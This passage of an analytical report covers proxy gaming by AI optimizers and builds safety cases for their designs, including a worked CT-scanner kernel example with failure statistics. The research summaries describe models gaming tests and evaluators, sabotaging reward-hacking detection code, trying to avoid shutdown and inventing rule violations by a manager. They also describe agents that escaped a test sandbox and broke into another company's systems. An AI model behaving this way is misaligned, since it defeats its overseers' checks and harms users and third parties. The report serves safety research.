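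Wafer caught the kernel because its speed was implausible. At that speed, the matrix multiplication alone would have required about ten times the GPU's peak rate. Wafer says roughly 1,000 times, which doesn't fit AMD's published figures. When Wafer tried to reproduce the result on a newer version of AMD's software, the kernel crashed immediately. If someone had put it in a library, it would have crashed for some users and returned garbage to others without warning.

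The lack of confirmed cases is very weak evidence that there are none. Kernel studies mostly test code in benchmarks and don't track it after deployment. Companies have little reason to publish such faults, and a slightly inaccurate kernel could do damage that nobody traces back to it. Small losses like these matter mainly if they accumulate, which Christiano feared and Ngo doubted. The kernel studies also don't cover chips or industrial plants, where incident records would be better evidence.

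Outside engineering design, at least one narrow system with an inflated score, Epic's sepsis tool, has reached the public. It was a predictor, not a design optimizer, but its failure reached patients despite its narrow scope.

A design that games an official test can reach millions of users and do harm for years. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that recognised an emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. The cars had been on sale for years before researchers measured their emissions on the road. People, not an optimizer, were responsible for this software, but it worked much like GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel, which checked for the benchmark's input size.

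### A habit that spreads

A language model that learns to game one task may change in other ways. When training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations, researchers call this emergent misalignment.

Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested this in *School of Reward Hacks*. They fine-tuned language models on more than a thousand short examples of an assistant gaming a stated grading method on harmless tasks, such as writing a poem or a simple function. The trained models gamed new tasks too, and some also misbehaved in other ways. GPT-4.1, for example, wrote fantasies about setting up a dictatorship and tried to avoid being shut down. However, the models learned the tricks from written examples rather than discovering them by pursuing a score.

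MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) reproduced more closely the way gaming normally arises. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, they took a pretrained model and told it about ways to cheat on coding tests, either in its prompt or through extra training on synthetic documents. One trick was to end the program before the tests ran, so that the evaluator recorded a success. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training, choosing tasks where these tricks worked.

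The model learned to cheat and also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious users and pretend to share its developers' aims. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

Three remedies worked. The most direct was to prevent the cheating. Another was to make the model's safety training more varied, because training on ordinary chat made it behave well in chat but not when it was working as an agent. The third was inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt says that cheating is acceptable. The model still cheated on nearly every task, but its broader misalignment fell by 75–90%. This suggests that what the model generalizes from cheating depends partly on how its training presents cheating.

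### Attempts to reproduce the effect

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four openly available models. In one version, the prompt described three ways to cheat and asked the model not to use them. All four models learned to cheat under most of the training settings, but the wider effects were inconsistent. In the most misaligned of these runs, misaligned behaviour averaged only 6.4% across six tests.

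Training on synthetic documents produced higher average rates of misaligned behavior in some runs, up to 12.8% for a model with 7 billion parameters. That model misbehaved in 65% of trials on one test and in no more than 5.5% on any of the others. In the test with the 65% rate, the model works as a trading assistant and misbehaves if it invents a rule violation by a human manager, after learning that its firm will expand AI trading if one more manager is found to have broken the rules.

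The documents may cause some of the misalignment. Misalignment rose in two of the four models after training on the documents, before any reinforcement learning. The other two, including the one that reached 12.8%, showed no significant change at that stage. Other researchers have trained open models to cheat frequently without documents or hints, and saw almost no wider misalignment.

Jose and Stastny (2026) got a clearer effect in *Shallow Beliefs* with another open model, Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so honest solutions failed. The prompt again gave hints about how to cheat. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to. With inoculation prompting, models that cheated ended up about as well behaved as those that had not learned to.

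Jose and Stastny also tried to give the model this attitude in advance, using about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find faults. Afterwards the model spoke favourably of reward hacking, even when challenged. But once it had learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents, the opposite of what a developer relying on its statements about cheating would have expected. On a combined scale from 0 to 1, the four runs with documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five without scored between 0.25 and 0.36.

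The evidence on inoculation prompting is also mixed. According to Jose and Stastny, Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from it. *Countdown-Code* (2026) instead tested whether cheating itself continues after training. Two small models had to write arithmetic expressions and could cheat by altering the test file. They cheated nearly every time with an added line in the training prompt, but the cheating almost disappeared when the researchers removed the line.

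Gaming therefore seems to spread to other behaviour, but not reliably. The spread depends on the model, the tasks and what the training prompt implies about cheating. These experiments also used general coding problems, so they don't show how often it would happen in models trained to optimize kernels.

### Why the habit needs somewhere to spread

The leading explanation is that a language model already contains the bad behaviour and that training on gaming brings it out. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to "misaligned personas". Strengthening such a pattern makes the model more misaligned, and weakening it makes the model less so. The damage may be easy to repair, since a little further training on harmless data can reverse it.

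The patterns appear to come from the text developers first train a model on. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, studied four open models. By adjusting single patterns, they could make a well-behaved model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, or return a misaligned model almost to normal. They searched a million web documents for text connected with these patterns and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts a similar pattern before any harmful training, so the pattern is more likely to be a cause of the misalignment than a by-product.

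Another experiment by Jose and Stastny fits this account. They wrote about 19,000 documents describing reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. Llama-3.3-70B did not already associate the two strongly, and learning to cheat did not normally change its answers to ethical questions. After the model was trained on the documents, learning to cheat made it give significantly more answers based on consequences. So learning to cheat can change a model's other behavior through an association that researchers trained into it.

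A chip-placement network has no such associations. Its training data contains no stories about villains, and it cannot express an attitude towards a colleague or a user. An evolutionary search over circuits usually contains even less that proxy gaming could corrupt.

A specialised network can still carry a fault from one design to the next. If engineers pre-train a placement network on many chips with a score that leaves out timing, it may produce layouts with poor timing for every new chip. That could be expensive, but the fault is still confined to chip placement.

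General models trained for a narrow task, such as the kernel-writing model Kevin, lack this protection. If a company trains such a model on a faulty kernel evaluator and then also uses it to review code or answer employees' questions, misalignment could appear in that other work. Keeping the model on kernel work would reduce this risk, but the company would be relying on a restriction on use, not on the system being narrow.

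It is less certain that the harm stays contained when a narrow agent is distilled from a general model, as Bengio and colleagues suggest. A small network that learns only to place components probably inherits nothing relevant, but a small language model that learns from a larger one's answers might inherit some of the larger model's associations along with its skill.

### Acting outside the test

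In July 2026, general-purpose AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their scorer worked. OpenAI says similar out-of-bounds probing had earned rewards during training and become more common.

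This is the most serious known example of gaming that did not stay local. It began with the same incentive that produces a gamed kernel, but the agents could write and run programs, understand that a scorer existed elsewhere, and pursue a plan over many steps.

Bengio and colleagues discuss a more extreme form of proxy gaming called reward tampering, in which an AI system takes control of the mechanism that rewards it. They cite a theoretical result that if a system can do this, its best strategy for maximizing reward is to tamper and then protect itself from interference. A placement network can't tamper this way because it can output only positions for components, and none of these lets it take over its scorer. Bengio and colleagues also recommend limiting how far ahead an AI system can plan, and a placement network has nothing to plan beyond the current layout.

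Some specialised optimizers can affect their surroundings because their candidates are programs that the evaluator runs. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes an example from GenProg, an evolutionary system for repairing software bugs. The evaluator compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files. With no answers to compare against, the evaluator gave perfect scores to that candidate and the rest of the population, although the programs were still broken.

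A blind search can damage its own evaluator, and if it has permission to delete files, it might damage something more valuable by accident. Breaking into another company's systems is much harder because it requires a series of steps that are useless on their own. Suppose an intrusion takes five steps, a random change has a 1-in-1,000 chance of producing each one, and the score rises only when all five are in place. A search would need about 10¹⁵ attempts, which would take a thousand machines over 30,000 years if each made one attempt a second.

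This calculation assumes that no step is rewarded on its own, which is reasonable because an ordinary evaluator for kernels or layouts isn't designed to reward partial progress towards an intrusion.

*Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* describes the same difference between older and recent systems. Specialised systems usually found exploits by random exploration, and the exploits were either simple or took a long time to learn. Recent general models often reason about how people are evaluating them and then carry out multi-step exploits. Engineers can reasonably expect a sandbox to contain exploits found by random exploration, but the Hugging Face incident is strong evidence that it may not contain a capable general agent.

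### What limited reach closes

The routes open to a system depend on what it knows and what its outputs can do.

| System | Gamed design enters use | Gaming spreads to other behaviour | System acts outside its test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that places chip components | Open | Closed | Closed |
| Evolutionary search over programs | Open | Closed | Open to simple accidents, unless a sandbox prevents them |
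| General model trained to write kernels | Open | Open, but the effect is inconsistent | Open if it can run code and reach other systems |

A route is "closed" here if the system lacks what the route requires. It isn't enough that nobody has seen a case. Engineers can be wrong about how a circuit interacts with its surroundings, as the evolved radio shows, although those circuits only received signals.

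Defenders of narrow AI therefore have a good response to concerns about the most alarming kinds of harm, because a specialised optimizer has limited reach. Its proxy gaming is very unlikely to lead to hostility towards people or an attack on another company. This argument applies only to systems that are actually narrow, so it does not cover a general model given a narrow job.

An AI system's narrowness does not limit the harm its designs can cause once they are in use, so a chip layout from a tiny specialised network needs the same scrutiny as one from a general model.

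A separate objection is that people can deliberately use narrow systems to do harm. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* argues that a malicious expert could use a model with strong biological capabilities to develop a weapon without general AI. This kind of misuse doesn't depend on a misleading score. The system may do exactly what its user intends, and a more accurate evaluator could make it more dangerous.

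## What a safety case that allows for proxy gaming must show

Engineers who put an optimizer's designs into service need to argue that the risk is acceptable even if the optimizer gamed its score. They usually present this argument as a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the method to the British nuclear industry in 1965. It adds that engineers should maintain a safety case from the start of development until they take the system out of service.

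### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, several of whom worked at the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), wrote a template for AI systems in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). It starts from a claim, such as "this model cannot turn a novice into a competent hacker". Arguments then split the claim into more specific ones or substitute a claim that is easier to test. Evidence, such as test results or expert judgement, supports the most specific claims. A defeater is a reason why the evidence may not support the claim.

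A proxy enters a safety case through substitution. Engineers can't test a ReLU kernel on every possible input, so they replace the claim that it computes ReLU with the claim that it matches PyTorch on the test inputs. The template requires them to write down the assumption that the test inputs are representative of real use. For KernelBench's ReLU task, that assumption is false because the inputs included no negative numbers. A reviewer who saw it written down would have known to check the test inputs, though writing it down would not have exposed the exploit by itself.

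People can also game a safety case. Goemans and colleagues warn that evaluators who want to show that a model is harmless have an incentive to pick tasks it does badly on. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) recommends that independent experts write an opposing "risk case", and that regulators read it alongside the safety case, as in a trial. The term comes from Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry into the crash of an RAF Nimrod aircraft. He proposed risk cases to make evaluators concentrate on how a system could fail.

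Outside review of AI safety cases is still new. For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six people spent about a day a week for three months looking for reasons to doubt the safety case Google DeepMind had published for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They could not tell which employees would use the model, how long the case was meant to remain valid, or whether it covered only the model or also the tools and safeguards around it. These questions should be much easier to answer for a program that only places chip components.

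### Inability and checked outputs

Developers make an inability argument when they claim that a system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting. Clymer and colleagues compare such a system to a robber who can't steal a diamond because he is an infant. For a general model, a red team (people who play the attacker) lists ways the model could do harm and designs safe test tasks that require similar skills. The developers then show that the model fails these tasks even after it has been trained on them.

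A checked-output argument is that the system may produce bad designs, but people will catch them in time. It is closest to what Clymer and colleagues call a control argument, which is that the system can't cause harm given the measures around it. They advise developers to assume that the system will use its best available strategy for getting past those measures. This is sensible for an optimizer, because a search for high scores is also a search for designs that pass the checks.

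Proxy gaming threatens the checked-output argument but hardly affects the inability argument for a specialised optimizer, because the optimizer's limited reach doesn't depend on its score. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* objects that Tool AI is unstable, since anyone can write a simple loop that queries a tool for the next action and carries it out. This is a serious objection to general models, but a placement network run in such a loop only produces more layouts.

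However, the inability argument covers only what the system does itself. DeepMind argued that a model would need the stealth of a top human expert to cause severe harm. The external reviewers replied with two accidents in which one accepted change was enough to cause such harm. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent over four million orders in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. Neither accident involved deception. An optimizer with no ability outside its task could produce a similarly damaging change that engineers then install, so a safety case for its designs has to rest mainly on checking its outputs.

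### A worked case

Suppose 20 hospitals use an evolutionary search to speed up the kernel that turns a CT scanner's X-ray measurements into images. (The example and its figures are invented.) The search can only rearrange and tune a fixed set of operations, so it is a specialised optimizer. The hospitals take 200,000 scans a year and already have a slower kernel that they trust. They want to prevent any image wrong enough to hide a tumour or show one that isn't there.

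| Claim | Evidence | Main defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The search cannot affect anything outside its test | A sandbox with no network access; candidates can only read a scan and write an image | The evaluator runs the candidates' code, so a hole in the sandbox would matter |
| A high score means a fast and accurate kernel | Comparison with the trusted kernel on 500 stored scans, with a timer that covers all the GPU's work | The 500 scans may include no patients with metal implants |
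| The chosen kernel is accurate for real patients | 3,000 randomly chosen recent scans that the search has never used, and scans of a test object with known contents | After a failure, engineers may adjust the kernel and reuse the same scans |
| A fault will show up before it affects many patients | A month in which both kernels process every scan but doctors see only the trusted kernel's images, then release to one hospital, then to all 20 | The fault may affect only a rare kind of scan |
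| The hospitals can undo a fault | The trusted kernel stays installed, and the hospitals keep the raw measurements so that they can remake images | A doctor may already have acted on a wrong image |

A safety case that allows for proxy gaming should still hold if the claim about the score is false. It includes the held-out scans, the trial month and the stored measurements for that reason. The case also covers one finished kernel rather than the search that produced it. If the hospitals run the search again, they need new held-out scans for the new kernel.

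The test object provides the only check on accuracy that doesn't compare the new kernel with the trusted one. The other checks would miss any error that the two kernels share. For its own example case, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists a similar defeater, in which two apparently separate claims rest on the same evaluation method.

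### Why three checks may be little better than one

Suppose the hospitals have three checks and each misses 10% of bad kernels. If the checks fail independently, only 0.1% of bad kernels pass all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) uses the same multiplication for backup components, also on the condition that their failures are independent.

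Now suppose that 5% of bad kernels pass all three checks because they go wrong only near metal implants, which none of the checks includes. Each check also misses about 5.3% of the other bad kernels, independently of the other checks, so it still misses 10% of all bad kernels. The search receives the results of the first two checks, and the third is held out.

| | Independent misses | Shared blind spot |
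|---|---|---|
| Bad kernels that any one check misses | 10% | 10% |
| Bad kernels that all three checks miss | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| Bad kernels that the held-out check misses, among those that passed the first two | 10% | 95% |

The search discards every kernel that fails a visible check. If the visible and held-out checks share a blind spot, the held-out check will also miss nearly all the bad kernels that remain. An engineer who tested the held-out check on ordinary bad kernels would find that it catches 90% of them, but it would catch only 5% of the bad kernels the search delivers.

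Even if the misses are independent, a bad kernel that the search delivers has a 10% chance of being accepted, not 0.1%. It has already passed the visible checks, so only the held-out check can still reject it.

The remedy is to make the held-out check fail in different ways from the visible ones. Clymer and colleagues suggest something similar for AI models that monitor other models. Developers can train the monitors on different data, then test whether their mistakes still coincide. The hospitals could also use mutation analysis to count how many planted faults pass all three checks, instead of multiplying the separate rates for each check.

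### What a clean trial proves

Suppose the chosen kernel makes no serious error on the 3,000 held-out scans. Setting the chance of n clean trials, (1 − p)^n, to 5% gives the highest failure rate p that is still plausible:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

With 3,000 clean trials, the hospitals can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%, which still allows up to 200 bad images a year. The trial month adds about 16,700 scans, and if those are clean too, they alone lower the limit to 0.018%, or 36 bad images a year. To show a rate below one in a million, the hospitals would need three million clean scans, which would take 15 years to collect.

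Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that completes a million miles without a test driver intervening, and conclude that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. But a car that averaged one failure per million miles would still have a 37% chance of completing a million miles without one. With 95% confidence, we can conclude only that the car averages no more than three failures per million miles.

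The 3/n rule also assumes that engineers test one kernel. If they test k kernels and keep one that passes, the limit rises to ln(20k)/n. For 100 kernels and 3,000 scans, the limit is 0.25%, and they would need about 7,600 scans, only about 2.5 times as many, to bring it back to 0.1%. But this formula holds only if the engineers choose all the candidates before they see any held-out results. If the search uses those results, neither formula applies.

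An average can also hide a fault that always affects the same patients. Suppose the kernel fails whenever a patient has a certain implant, which appears in one scan in 5,000. A random sample of 3,000 scans would have a 55% chance of including no such patient. The overall failure rate would be 0.02%, well within the limit, but every patient with the implant would get a bad image. The hospitals should therefore test rare groups separately. Even 300 clean scans of patients with the implant would be enough to put an upper bound of 1% on that group's failure rate.

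### Where the numbers could come from

In the Keep The Future Human chapter, Aguirre demands a number and a reason to believe it, and compares this to other safety-critical fields, where engineers calculate and publish figures such as the average time between failures. Goemans and colleagues deliberately avoid a numerical threshold for general models because they think attaching one to today's test results would suggest a precision that nobody can yet achieve.

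Narrow AI has an advantage here. The hospitals know what their kernel is for and can draw a random sample of the scans it will process, whereas no one can draw a comparable sample of everything people will ask a general model to do. But the sample represents only current scans. If the hospitals buy a different scanner, they have to reopen the safety case because the old trials may no longer apply.

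The chance of a mistake in the safety argument limits how low a failure rate anyone should believe. Suppose engineers calculate a failure rate of one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that their argument contains a mistake and the true rate is one in a thousand. The expected rate is then about 11 in a million, and almost all of it comes from the possible mistake. More trials of the same kind won't help if the mistake is in how the engineers chose the trials.

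Aguirre hopes that mathematical proof can bring failure rates close to zero. Dalrymple and colleagues describe how this might work with three components. A world model describes how the AI system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification or the chance that it doesn't is below some limit.

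In one of their examples, which is close to kernel optimization, an AI system translates a program into another programming language. The specification requires the new program to be equivalent to the old one and free of certain security flaws. The world model needs to cover only the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. Similarly, a proof that the CT kernel stays within a stated tolerance of the trusted kernel on every permitted input would give the hospitals stronger assurance than three million clean scans could.

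*Formal Verification is Overrated* argues that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for current verification tools. That matters less for design optimizers, because engineers can verify the kernel without verifying whatever wrote it. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise argue that a proof about a system's output is enough even if nobody understands the system.

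The talk's other objection is harder to avoid. If a proof depends on a world model, engineers must still show that the model matches reality. *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to rule out certain faults in the landing software, but this did not guarantee a safe landing. According to the post, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

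A reader of the post objected that it attacks the most ambitious proposals, such as proving that a DNA sequence is harmless to humans, when Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest much narrower ones, such as a DNA synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens. The CT kernel is also a narrow case. A proof could plausibly settle whether the two kernels agree, but not whether the scanner's detector is misaligned or whether the tolerance is tight enough to preserve a small tumour in the image.

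Dalrymple and colleagues respond to doubts about world models by including the uncertainty in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system with a proof of safety over n steps is safe with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If each scan counts as a step and ε is one in a million, the hospitals would have at least an 82% chance of getting through a year's 200,000 scans without a failure. But someone has to justify that value of ε, and doing so with clean trials again takes three million of them. A proof can therefore bound the software's probability of failure, but a bound for the whole scanner still depends on measurement.

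### Reversible and irreversible uses

The hospitals can make up for some of this uncertainty by continuing to check after release. Suppose they keep running the trusted kernel on a random 10% of scans and compare the images. Each bad image then has a one-in-ten chance of being checked, so on average they will catch a fault by its tenth bad image, however rare the fault is. They can then switch back to the trusted kernel and remake the affected images.

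Remaking images works only if the hospitals still have the measurements. A fault that affects one scan in 20,000 would produce ten bad images a year, so the hospitals might need to keep the measurements for a year or more. Remaking an image also doesn't help a patient who has already had the wrong treatment, so the use is reversible only to the extent that doctors confirm a diagnosis in other ways before acting on it.

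Suppose the hospitals use the same search to speed up the kernel that calculates radiation doses for cancer treatment. Ten bad results before anyone notices could mean ten patients with the wrong dose, which can't be reversed. Clymer and colleagues recommend lower acceptable probabilities for graver harms, as aviation regulators require. For radiotherapy, the hospitals would need either a much lower failure rate than their trials can support or a check on every treatment before it begins.

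A hospital may have time to check every treatment plan. Suppose the planning software tries 200 arrangements of the radiation beams for each patient, and the trusted kernel takes a minute to calculate each dose. The new kernel takes six seconds, which cuts the total from 200 minutes to 20. Checking the final plan with the trusted kernel adds one minute, so the hospital keeps most of the gain in speed. The check is essential because the software picks the plan with the best calculated dose, so it tends to favor plans whose dose the new kernel gets wrong. With the check, no patient receives a dose that only the new kernel has calculated.

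A pacemaker must act too quickly for a slower program to confirm each decision. Before the first patient receives the device, its manufacturer needs about three million error-free trials on representative heart rhythms, or a proof that can replace most of them, to be 95% confident that an optimized circuit misreads fewer than one rhythm in a million.
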